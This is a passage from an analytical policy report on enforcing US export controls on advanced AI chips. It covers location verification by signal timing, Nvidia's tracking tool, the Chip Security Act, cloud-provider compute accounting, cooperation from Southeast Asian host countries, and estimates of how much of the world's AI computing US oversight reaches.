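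They also want BIS to accredit private auditors, since it can't do all this work itself. No such system exists yet. Its success would depend on who chooses the auditor, because a seller that pays for an audit and wants to keep a customer has reason to pick a lenient one. Prosecutors say insiders at Super Micro arranged for a lenient auditor. BIS could reduce the problem by assigning auditors at random.

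All of these methods start from a declared site. In the late 1980s, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors checked declared facilities in Iraq but missed a secret nuclear weapons program. The agency later began to judge each country on a wider range of information.

For chips, some of that information could come from insiders. A warehouse worker or shipping clerk who has seen servers leave could tell BIS more than it would learn from many routine visits. A bill that the US Senate passed in 2026 would pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from their reports and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House still had to vote on it. If a report led to a penalty as large as the $252 million that BIS imposed on the equipment maker Applied Materials in 2026, the reward would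 be between $25 million and $76 million.

### Timing a chip's reply

A site visit shows where chips are on one day. Delay-based location verification could check them continuously. It uses a secret cryptographic key, already built into Nvidia's recent AI chips, that lets each chip prove its identity. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with the key, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

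Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, and the signal has to go out and come back. This sets a limit:

Maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. The table applies the formula to a landmark server in Singapore.

| Round trip | Maximum distance | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
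| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | The chip is in Singapore, Johor or close by; Kuala Lumpur is too far |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta but not in mainland China |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | The chip could be in Johor or in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away |

The result holds even if the signal travels faster than it would in fiber. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip can reach at most 1,500 km away. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore.

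Extra delay makes a chip look farther away than it is, never closer, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is where it should be. A slow reply proves very little, because a chip in Johor on a congested network might take as long to reply as a chip in Shenzhen. A missing reply is also ambiguous, since the chip may be broken, switched off or still in a warehouse. BIS would have to treat slow or missing replies as reasons to send an inspector, not as proof of smuggling.

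How close the server must be depends on how far the chip is from the border. A server in Singapore is close enough to show that a chip in Johor is not in China. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a chip there would have to reply to a local server in a millisecond or two. Regulators could also combine measurements from several servers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes drawing a circle around each server and looking for the chip where the circles overlap. It warns that indirect routes and network congestion make the estimated distances less reliable.

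Little has been published on the method's accuracy. Researchers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100, but Avellar and Grunewald call that version rudimentary and give no margin of error. For ordinary internet computers, *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) cites a best-case accuracy of a few hundred meters. That figure is a poor guide to AI chips, whose owners may have reason to mislead the system. The main question in export control is usually which country a chip is in, so an error of 100 km often doesn't matter.

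The system would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. The upper estimate for running the servers is about a tenth of the $122 million that BIS has for enforcement.

Someone who controls the network path, a landmark server or a chip's secret key may also be able to falsify the result. Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding servers near high-risk countries and keeping a register that ties each chip to one address. They still rate the method as highly effective, though this rating is their judgment and is not based on a test against a determined opponent.

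### Nvidia's monitoring program

In 2025, Nvidia introduced its own version, Fleet Intelligence, as optional software for data center operators. The program estimates location from data that servers report about themselves and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool less optional in two steps. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relayed the report, reported that enrollment otherwise remained voluntary and that Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on November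 30 Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool.

Nvidia plans to use the software to confirm chips' identities and locations during BIS inspections. It also plans to make its own physical checks after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not said how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to an operator that refuses. The obvious penalty is to stop supplying the operator, which would hurt any cloud company that wants to grow.

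Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement. If all of them were B200s, they would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, little more than 1% of the total that Epoch AI estimates chip designers have supplied. Coverage should grow quickly if Nvidia enforces the new rule, but the rule as announced doesn't cover US companies with data centers abroad, such as Oracle in Johor, and it may not cover a university or a telecoms company that buys servers for its own use.

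A front company that plans to ship its servers to China has no reason to install the software, so Nvidia would have to compare the number of chips it sold with the number running the software and ask about the difference. That is easy for servers sold directly to a large operator and harder for those that pass through several resellers. The comparison would also come late, because a buyer can plausibly take weeks to install servers. Prosecutors allege that more than $510 million of Super Micro servers left for China within weeks of their sale.

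### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored the House version. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location verification, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports.

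The bill has three main parts, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*:

- The Commerce Department must require location verification for advanced AI chips that companies export.
- Chipmakers must tell the government when they have credible information that a chip has gone to someone who may not have it.
- Commerce must study further safeguards against theft, misuse and diversion.

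The bill leaves the choice of technology open. Avellar and Grunewald quote its requirement for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law, which delay-based checks would probably satisfy. Because the requirement applies to exports, it would do little about chips already abroad unless their owners updated them. The bill's reporting duty could matter as much as the tracking, since a chipmaker that noticed a large gap between chips sold and chips reporting in would have to disclose it.

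The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. By November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defense bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, to which the White House had added provisions on Chinese use of overseas data centers. On December 3, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include both in the final text. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the bills had changed little in the negotiations. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, as it has every year for half a century.

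### Objections from chipmakers and customers

Nvidia's main public objection has been about security. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). This is a good argument against letting anyone disable a chip remotely. It applies much less to a location check, which has the chip sign a message and measures how long the reply takes. Any new software on a chip can contain flaws, but Nvidia now runs such a system itself, so it evidently considers the risk manageable. Opponents have reason to worry that Commerce's study of further safeguards will lead to demands for remote shutdown.

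Operators may also not want a US company or agency to track their equipment, though reply times alone usually give only a rough location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more private design in which the chip measures its own distance from a server and reports only that it is within a permitted area. The design would need stronger protection for the chip's secret key than current chips have. The location of a large data center is hardly a secret. Data on how busy the chips are is more commercially sensitive, but regulators don't need it to check which country the chips are in.

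Customer trust is the hardest problem. Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against putting tracking features into its chips, and buyers elsewhere may ask what else the United States could do with those features. A technical explanation will not fully reassure a government that distrusts Washington. Distrust could matter less to an operator that needs a bank loan or its next shipment, because reliable evidence that its chips are in place makes both easier to get. In 2026 few buyers had a comparable alternative to Nvidia, so most would probably accept the checks, though they might not if other suppliers caught up.

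Chipmakers also complain about the cost of compliance. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says the Chip Security Act could create new costs for Nvidia, but the estimated cost of landmark servers is tiny compared with its revenue. Nvidia has also softened its position. In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, and by late 2026 the company was presenting its own tracking tool as a way to fight diversion.

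### What a cloud provider can observe

BIS can't tell who is using 5,000 chips in Johor just from knowing they are there. The operator knows, and it can estimate the size of a training run from its billing records without reading any of the customer's data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) explains how to do this accounting, and Avellar and Grunewald base their proposed audits on it.

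Take a customer that rents 2,000 H100s for 60 days. The bill shows 2.88 million chip-hours, slightly more than DeepSeek reported for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3. At 16 bits, an H100 performs at most 9.895 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the provider can calculate:

- **At 30% of peak speed:** 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP
- **At 60% of peak speed:** 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP
- **At full speed, which no real run reaches:** 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

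The invoice alone therefore gives the size of the run to within about a factor of two, and it shows that the customer could not have performed 10^26 operations with those chips in that time. The provider can narrow the range further by also measuring how hard the chips worked or how much electricity they drew.

Invoices are less useful for the 2026 remote access rule, which limits how much computing power a customer can use at once. An invoice for 2.88 million chip-hours could cover 2,000 chips for two months, well above the rule's threshold of 758 H100s, or 329 chips for a year, well below it. To distinguish the two cases, an auditor needs the provider's allocation logs, which record which chips each customer had and when.

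The pattern of use also hints at the type of work. In a large training run, thousands of chips work together for weeks, constantly exchanging results inside the building but sending and receiving little data over the internet. A service that answers users' questions usually runs on smaller groups of chips, and its traffic rises and falls with the users' day. A provider can see these differences in traffic volume even if the customer encrypts the content.

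These hints are not proof, because a scientific simulation can look like a training run. A developer that improves a model by having it generate many answers and learn from them also combines the patterns of training a model and running one. How much a provider can see depends on what it sells. A provider that manages the software has detailed usage data, while one that rents out whole servers may see little beyond electricity use and network traffic.

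None of this shows what the model is for. Providers can compare a customer's declared purpose with its business records, and a small trading company that rents thousands of chips should attract questions. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that some of the most dangerous uses, such as weapons research, may not need much computing power. Audits of provider records are good at finding large developers but often miss small, harmful projects.

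### Split runs and resellers

A provider sees only its own part of a customer's work. If a developer buys the same 2.88 million chip-hours in equal shares from four unrelated companies, each bills for 720,000, or about 10^24 FLOP at 40% of peak speed. That could be a modest training run or a busy chatbot. Finding the total would require billing records from all four competitors, perhaps in four countries, and the developer may have signed each contract through a different subsidiary.

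If the four clusters work on one model at the same time, they have to send updates to one another, and each provider may notice heavy outgoing traffic. But the provider can't tell whether the customer is training a model across several sites or copying files to a backup. If the customer ran a separate project at each site, providers would have even less to notice.

To share information as Avellar and Grunewald propose, cloud companies would need a reliable way to recognize the same customer under different names, and legal permission to tell competitors about their customers. They would also need to report more often than twice a year. If a 60-day training run began just after one report, the developer would have the weights about four months before the next.

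Resellers hide who is using the chips as well as the total. A wholesale provider in Johor may rent 3,000 chips to a Singapore company that rents them on to twenty others. The wholesaler sees only one customer in its logs, with steady, heavy use, and only the reseller knows whether one of the twenty is a Shenzhen developer using most of the chips. An auditor would have to follow the contracts down to the company whose engineers log in, and at each step would need the cooperation of a business that may be in another country.

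## Getting the host countries to cooperate

US officials who want to count servers or read a reseller's contracts in Johor have limited power there. BIS can threaten to cut off a company's chips, but only the host country can search the company's offices, seize its records or make its staff testify. The host country is the one where the data center stands, regardless of the nationality of its owner, chips or customers.

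BIS cannot insist on inspecting a company abroad. Its inspection of Megaspeed in Singapore on June 24, 2025 was voluntary, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Under an October 2022 rule, BIS may tighten restrictions on companies whose governments prevent such checks, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* explains. A refusal can therefore have serious consequences, but BIS still doesn't know what is in the building while the refusal lasts.

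Host authorities also hold much of the evidence that US investigators lack.

| Host authority | What it holds or can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Customs | Import and export declarations; power to open shipments | Malaysian officers seized 102 servers in 2026 |
| Police and courts | Interviews, searches, charges | Singapore police interviewed Megaspeed's former chief executive and held her passport |
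| Company register | Directors, shareholders, parent companies | Records of the Kuala Lumpur company that the developer with the hard drives set up |
| Power regulator or utility | Grid connections and electricity use | Thailand's data center capacity, which US officials compared with OBON's purchases |
| Industry ministry | Investment approvals | Malaysia's 117 approved data center projects |

These authorities collect the information for their own reasons, such as taxing imports or planning the power grid, so perhaps nobody has ever compared their records.

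### Malaysia

Malaysia controls exports of sensitive goods under its Strategic Trade Act 2010. In July 2025 its trade ministry announced that companies would need a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin, or to move them through Malaysia to another country. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), which relays a statement by Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo, gives the date as July 2026.

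The term "US-origin" could cause trouble in court. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, and under the EAR an American design doesn't make a chip US-origin. Malaysian officials presumably mean chips that US companies designed, but a defendant could argue that the term doesn't cover them.

Even with the permit requirement, Malaysia's government admits that it has no specific law to stop companies from physically re-exporting chips, according to The Rakyat Post. The permit matters only when chips reach the border. Until then, a buyer apparently has no duty under Malaysian law to keep the chips where it said it would install them, or to report selling them.

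On November 18, 2026, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said he had received no evidence that tenants of Malaysian data centers had re-exported chips in breach of US rules. He wanted names and shipping manifests. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Twelve days later, Gigabyte announced that it had traced the rack in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer. Johari then urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks, although Malaysian customs officers clear the imports.

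Deputy Trade Minister Sim Tze Tzin told the Malaysian Senate that the government had directed all data center operators using advanced chips of five nanometers and below to comply with the 2026 US remote access rule. The five-nanometer threshold refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, while the US controls depend mainly on TPP. The directive therefore leaves out Nvidia's A100, a seven-nanometer chip just above the main US cutoff of 4,800 TPP, and includes ordinary server processors that the US rule does not cover.

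It is also unclear what would happen to an operator that ignored the instruction. In a written reply to The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, Johari said his ministry had not yet issued an official notice because it was still seeking clarification from Washington. Until Malaysia has its own law, the penalty operators have most reason to fear is losing their next delivery of US chips.

AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that the government was considering such a law, which would monitor data centers and their use of high-performance chips. Johari said so on November 12, four days before BIS released its rule. Operators would have to disclose their electricity consumption and how many AI chips under US export controls they import. The Digital Ministry expects to bring its data center bill to Parliament in 2027. Operators with large Chinese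 customers need US licenses by February 17, so the law will probably come too late to help anyone check those applications.

Chip counts and power use also don't identify who logs in. When Johari answered The Star's questions, his ministry had no details of operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper this was understandable because nobody had required operators to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements. He recommends a confidential reporting channel that would let officials find the affected sites without exposing trade secrets. Co-location landlords, who own most of the region's data centers, would still have little to report.

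### Singapore

Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 24, 2026, "We do not enforce America's export controls," adding that the country didn't want companies to use it to get around them (The Straits Times, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). Singapore instead prosecutes companies for lying to suppliers about who will use the servers, a form of fraud that carries up to 20 years in prison.

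Singapore charged four people and four companies between February 2025 and July 2026. In November it brought charges over the 917 servers, raising the total to five people and six companies. The Ministry of Home Affairs reports no convictions.

Fraud law lets Singapore act without taking a side between Washington and Beijing. Prosecutors also don't have to prove where the servers ended up, as long as they can show that the buyer lied. But the law protects suppliers from deception, so it doesn't cover a company that openly buys servers to rent to a Shenzhen developer. It is also harder to show that the buyer deceived the supplier if the supplier's own staff were part of the scheme, as US prosecutors allege at Super Micro.

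In the Megaspeed investigation, the problem was instead that Singapore needed evidence from abroad. Companies under investigation had exported servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to what the companies had declared. They needed records from the countries the servers came from and went to. They asked Super Micro for information and got little. They asked US authorities for help on July 7, 2025, and again several times from September. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said it had received only limited help by November 2026.

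In February 2026 police concluded that they didn't have enough evidence against Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role, and barred her from returning. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since February 2025.

US agencies may have had a good reason to hold back, since prosecutors may not have wanted to share evidence before they charged people connected to Super Micro in March 2026. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, declined to speculate but said that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for such decisions, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Still, a government whose requests go unanswered has less reason to respond quickly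 to the next US request.

Singapore's government knows more about the chips used in the country than about those billed there but shipped elsewhere, which cause more concern. Wong said the government tracks the chips in Singapore's own data centers and knows "exactly how they are deployed", and he offered to help US officials check them. But those are a small part of the chips billed to Singapore, which accounts for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Most of the rest go straight to other countries, and Wong acknowledged that his government doesn't have full information on where they end up.

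### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

BIS lists Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil for the same reason as Malaysia and Singapore, because it sees a high risk of diversion in all five. The public evidence varies by country. For Thailand, it includes the OBON allegations and the US Commerce Department's move on November 23 to put a Thai company linked to Megaspeed on its Entity List. An inquiry into OBON could embarrass the Thai government, because the company has links to the national AI initiative. Thailand had attracted about $22.6 billion in data center investment by February 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*.

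In Indonesia's best-known case, INF Tech rented Indosat's chips, so stricter customs checks would have made no difference. None of the prominent cases involves Brazil, which BIS may have listed as a precaution.

### Investment, sovereignty and China

Malaysia has the most to lose in the region. Data center and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion ($30 billion), or about 35%, of the RM350.4 billion of investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The day after BIS released the 2026 rule, shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian companies that depend on data center construction, fell nearly 20%.

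The expected damage to the whole economy is smaller. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports an estimate by the Malaysian bank CIMB that growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower in its worst case, in which data centers suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of construction. The economy is growing at about 5% a year, so it would lose less than a twentieth of its growth. Losing access to US chips for years would presumably do much more damage, which helps explain why ministers promised to comply within two days.

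Second Finance Minister Amir Hamzah Azizan also played down the danger, saying that most of the largest cloud providers in Malaysia are Western companies that use their data centers mainly for themselves. The American companies can keep importing chips without a destination-based license. But Natixis linked much of Malaysia's operating capacity to China, so smaller local operators have more to lose than Amir suggested.

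Singapore is more concerned with its reputation. Teo noted that about 6,000 US companies operate there and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently announced new activities. She wants legitimate businesses to keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure, and a reputation for tolerating smugglers would threaten that access.

Host countries that cooperate give up some sovereignty. Under the 2026 rule, a Malaysian operator may need US permission to take on a Chinese customer in Malaysia. Malaysia's ministers have accepted this more openly than Singapore's. Amir said Malaysia would comply with whatever rules the relevant country set, while Wong wants a mechanism through which "America can do its own enforcement."

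China's government rejects the rule. On November 17 Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Long-arm jurisdiction is the application of one state's law to conduct in another. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026) reports that he also accused the United States of breaking understandings between the two governments. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persists but also asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both outlets are state media, and neither report includes comment on the smuggling cases. The ministries warned the United States but did not threaten the host countries.

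"Long-arm" describes the rule's reach fairly, since BIS claims a say over a contract between a Malaysian operator and a Chinese customer. Whether that is unreasonable depends on whether a supplier may attach lasting conditions to its technology. Companies that buy Nvidia chips today know the conditions. China's complaint is stronger for companies that bought before November 2026, most of which understood that renting was allowed.

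### Penalties, agreements and shared records

BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the 2026 rule. It lists import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, a lower status in the US export control system, and trade bans on the foreign companies involved as possible responses. Import restrictions would hurt most, because they could affect exporters that have nothing to do with data centers. License requirements are a weaker threat to the five listed countries, which already face them.

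It is hard to measure how much a government tolerates smuggling, because governments that inspect more containers tend to find more smuggled servers. If BIS judged countries by the number of known cases, it would punish Malaysia for its seizures. It could judge them better by how they respond to credible leads.

Malaysia does seem to respond to pressure, though not only to pressure from the new rule. The Malaysian government announced its permit requirement and its plan for a monitoring law before BIS released the rule. Afterward it told operators to comply, and after the Entity List additions of November 23 it promised to tell them not to host or serve the blacklisted firms. It says that only two of the three companies the United States called Malaysian are Malaysian.

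An agreement can offer a host country something in return. Singapore and the United States agreed on November 17 to follow up on practical steps, and Wong described an arrangement for sharing information while US officials handle enforcement. This would let Singapore help without enforcing a foreign law. The United Arab Emirates may be another model, since the license requirement there exempts deals that involve only companies BIS has approved in advance, as Holland & Knight explains.

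Host governments may doubt how long such a bargain would last. The AI Diffusion Rule offered countries a doubled cap in return for assurances, and the Trump administration abandoned it four months after it was published. BIS's summary of the 2026 rule explains only how a country gets onto the list. BIS could make its current demands more persuasive by also saying what a country must do to get off it.

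Shared records would help both sides, and Malaysia already plans to collect some of the necessary data. Suppose sellers' records show 10,000 H100s sold to Malaysian buyers, customs recorded 9,400 arriving, and data centers declare 8,000. Then 600 chips either never arrived or entered under a false description, and 1,400 entered but are not in any declared data center. Officials could also check electricity use, since 8,000 busy H100s should draw about 10 megawatts before cooling. Some of the missing chips may be in warehouses or with lawful new owners, but officials would know which buyers to ask.

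The register that Avellar and Grunewald propose, which ties each chip to an address, would make this comparison more precise. Serial numbers would reveal whether someone had swapped new chips for old ones, even when the totals match. The main obstacle is trust. Nvidia would have to reveal its customers to a foreign government, and a host government might worry that Washington would use the records to blacklist its companies. The two sides could start with totals for each buyer and exchange serial numbers only when the totals don't match.

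The supplier countries Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands could also adopt the same controls. Singapore objects to enforcing unilateral controls, and it would be harder to call them unilateral if these countries shared them. Their governments could also supply evidence that BIS lacks. Taiwan, for example, has jurisdiction over Gigabyte, and Taiwanese prosecutors have brought their own smuggling charges.

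The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. It is unsuitable here because it decides by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block new controls. A smaller group could move faster, but its members would lose business. For example, Tencent rents its B200 chips from a Japanese cloud provider, so if Japan joined, it would be restricting its own cloud operators as well as its exports.

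### Moving to the next unlisted country

If BIS makes it harder to build data centers in Malaysia, operators can build in a country that isn't on its list. As BIS tightened its controls on China, demand for advanced chips similarly fell there and rose in neighboring countries, according to National Law Review.

Moving a large rental to another country now achieves much less. The license requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies applies worldwide, so an operator that put ByteDance's planned cluster in India instead of Malaysia would still need a license. A new site also needs a building and a grid connection, and many Chinese customers have signed long leases at the old site.

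Moving to another country is much more useful to smugglers, because a front company needs no power supply of its own. It also helps operators who rent to Chinese customers in amounts below the threshold and want chips without applying for a license. Both would look for a country that BIS hasn't listed. Their choice is limited because BIS has restored an older license requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster, and those groups include much of the Middle East and Central Asia.

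The Secretary of Commerce can list another country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Even so, BIS did not list Malaysia until 19 months after the country's imports of processors from Taiwan surged in March and April 2025. Officials could notice the next surge within a few months if they monitored import statistics.

A host country's own export law can partly make up for that delay. India, which BIS hasn't put on its new list, already controls exports of certain advanced chips and the computers that contain them, and its government has confirmed no comparable smuggling case, according to Outlook India. If an Indian buyer tried to send servers on to China, Indian customs would have legal grounds to stop them whether or not BIS had listed India. Officers would still have to recognize the servers if the shipping papers misdescribed them.

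## Judging how much of the world's AI computing one country covers

License applications, inspections and host countries' records each cover particular buyers or buildings. Judging how much of the world's AI computing they cover together requires an estimate of all AI chips worldwide, sorted by how much US officials could learn about them.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the most detailed public count, covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and converts their chips into H100 equivalents (H100e). Most of its estimates have a 90% range whose top is about twice its bottom. Epoch AI estimates that the companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but that perhaps only 16 million were running because new chips take months to install.

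Epoch AI uses customs records to work out where the chips went. The method works because Taiwanese firms package nearly all advanced AI chips, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world.

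### A low and a high figure

The table applies those shares to the 20 million H100e. "Seen" means the chips are on US soil, where officials can question the owner directly. "Reachable" means US law gives officials some authority over the chips or their owner, but they depend on a company abroad for the facts. "Out of reach" means officials are unlikely to get an answer through any US legal order.

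| Where the chips are | Million H100e, end of 2025 | Share | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| On US soil | 14.4 | 72% | Seen |
| Abroad, owned by US firms | 1.8 | 9% | Reachable by law but mostly unseen |
| Abroad, owned by other firms | 1.8 | 9% | Reachable by law but mostly unseen |
| In China, lawfully imported | 0.6 | 3% | Out of reach |
| Smuggled into China | 0.7 | 3% | Out of reach |
| Chinese-made | 0.7 | 4% | Out of reach |

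The low figure for coverage is therefore 72%, and the high figure is 90%.

Two of the table's divisions are guesses. Nobody publishes how much of the computing power abroad belongs to US firms, so the table splits it evenly between them and other owners. The split between lawful imports and Chinese-made chips is also a guess, and is nearly even. Neither guess changes the low or the high figure.

The smuggling estimate matters more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The high coverage figure would be 92% at the low end of that range and 85% at the high end.

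These figures are for the end of 2025, and the total is growing fast. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 23 million H100e in 2026, more than all five companies had sold by the end of 2025. The United States took 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to 何. If it took the same share of Nvidia's chips throughout 2026, the low figure would rise to about 75%.

China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, so the average chip there is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. An official who knew only the number of chips in each country would overestimate China's computing power.

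The US government has only a partial view of the chips on US soil. Officials could find most of them by writing to a few companies, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate. But no one has to tell the government who uses the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a cluster's location doesn't determine its users, because many clusters are available over a network. King knows of no cloud provider that tells the US government how much computing power its Chinese customers rent, if providers track this at all.

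The share of chips whose users regularly appear in reports to a US authority would be far below 72%. It would include exports under license, the deliveries to US-owned data centers that suppliers now report each month, and very little else. No one has published enough data to calculate it.

### Why the percentage can mislead

Officials could see most of the world's AI chips and still miss a cluster large enough to train a large model, because a developer needs only one. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 29,000 H100s for that long. That is 0.15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Even if US officials could see 90% of all computing power, the remaining 2 million H100 equivalents would be enough for nearly 70 such clusters.

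The US officials' estimate of smuggled chips, 115,000 or more, can serve as a test. Suppose they were all H100s, all in one building, and all working on one run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of peak speed:

FLOP = 115,000 × 9.895 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.9 × 10^26

That amount of computing is about four times the 2023 US reporting threshold and ten times what was used to train the largest Llama 3 model. It is an upper bound for that many H100s, but Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled through 2025 is about four times as large. The building would need around 144 megawatts, not counting cooling.

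Smugglers' customers are unlikely to have put their chips in one place. The next table divides the same 115,000 H100s equally among more sites.

| Number of sites | H100s at each | FLOP per site in 100 days | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115,000 | 3.9 × 10^26 | Ten times the largest Llama 3 model |
| 4 | 28,750 | 9.8 × 10^25 | Just under the 2023 reporting threshold |
| 50 | 2,300 | 7.9 × 10^24 | More than twice DeepSeek-V3 |
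| 1,000 | 115 | 3.9 × 10^23 | About an eighth of DeepSeek-V3 |

The public evidence points toward the lower rows. Epoch AI collected examples of sales inside China from press investigations. Many sellers moved dozens of chips a month, one vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Epoch AI estimates that the Super Micro servers held perhaps 80,000 chips in all. Prosecutors say those servers went on to China through a network of brokers, which suggests many final buyers. The largest smuggled cluster is still unknown. According to HeadTopics, The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had developed a model on thousands of chips that others had dismantled abroad and brought into China.

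The Chinese government is also trying to make scattered chips more useful. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, China's National Unified Computing Power Network, launched in 2022, is meant to pool computing power across the country like an electrical grid. Pooling helps put idle chips to work on separate jobs, but it helps much less with a single large job, which needs fast links between the chips.

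Mixing chip types reduces the total further. Epoch AI counts 400 of the older A100s as 126 H100e, so each A100 has a little under a third of an H100's power. If half of the 115,000 chips were A100s and each chip got the same amount of work, the H100s would have to wait for the A100s, and the run would reach only about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The owner would do better to use only the H100s, which could perform 2 × 10^26 FLOP, or to write software that gives the faster chips more work.

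The mix of chips can also raise the figure. If all 115,000 were B200s, at 36,000 TPP each, the run would reach nearly 9 × 10^26 FLOP. The same number of chips could therefore perform anywhere from about 10^26 FLOP to almost ten times as much, so the inspector's list of chip models matters as much as the count.

### The argument for worldwide oversight

The AI Diffusion Rule rested on the idea that one country could oversee AI computing everywhere. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* described the aim as keeping computing power tied to US oversight wherever companies deploy it. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

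1. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of advanced chips.
2. Nearly all such chips come from companies that US law can bind.
3. The United States can therefore attach conditions to their sale.
4. Those conditions reveal who holds the chips and who uses them.
5. So US officials can find out who trains leading models anywhere in the world.

The fourth step is weak even where the other steps are sound, because most of the information comes from buyers and operators, some of whom lie. Better checks could strengthen it, but four other problems are harder to fix.

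Conditions on a sale bind only future buyers, and by November 2026 chips equivalent to tens of millions of H100s had already left the factory. BIS claims authority over new uses of old chips, but its real influence over their owners comes from most of them wanting to buy more.

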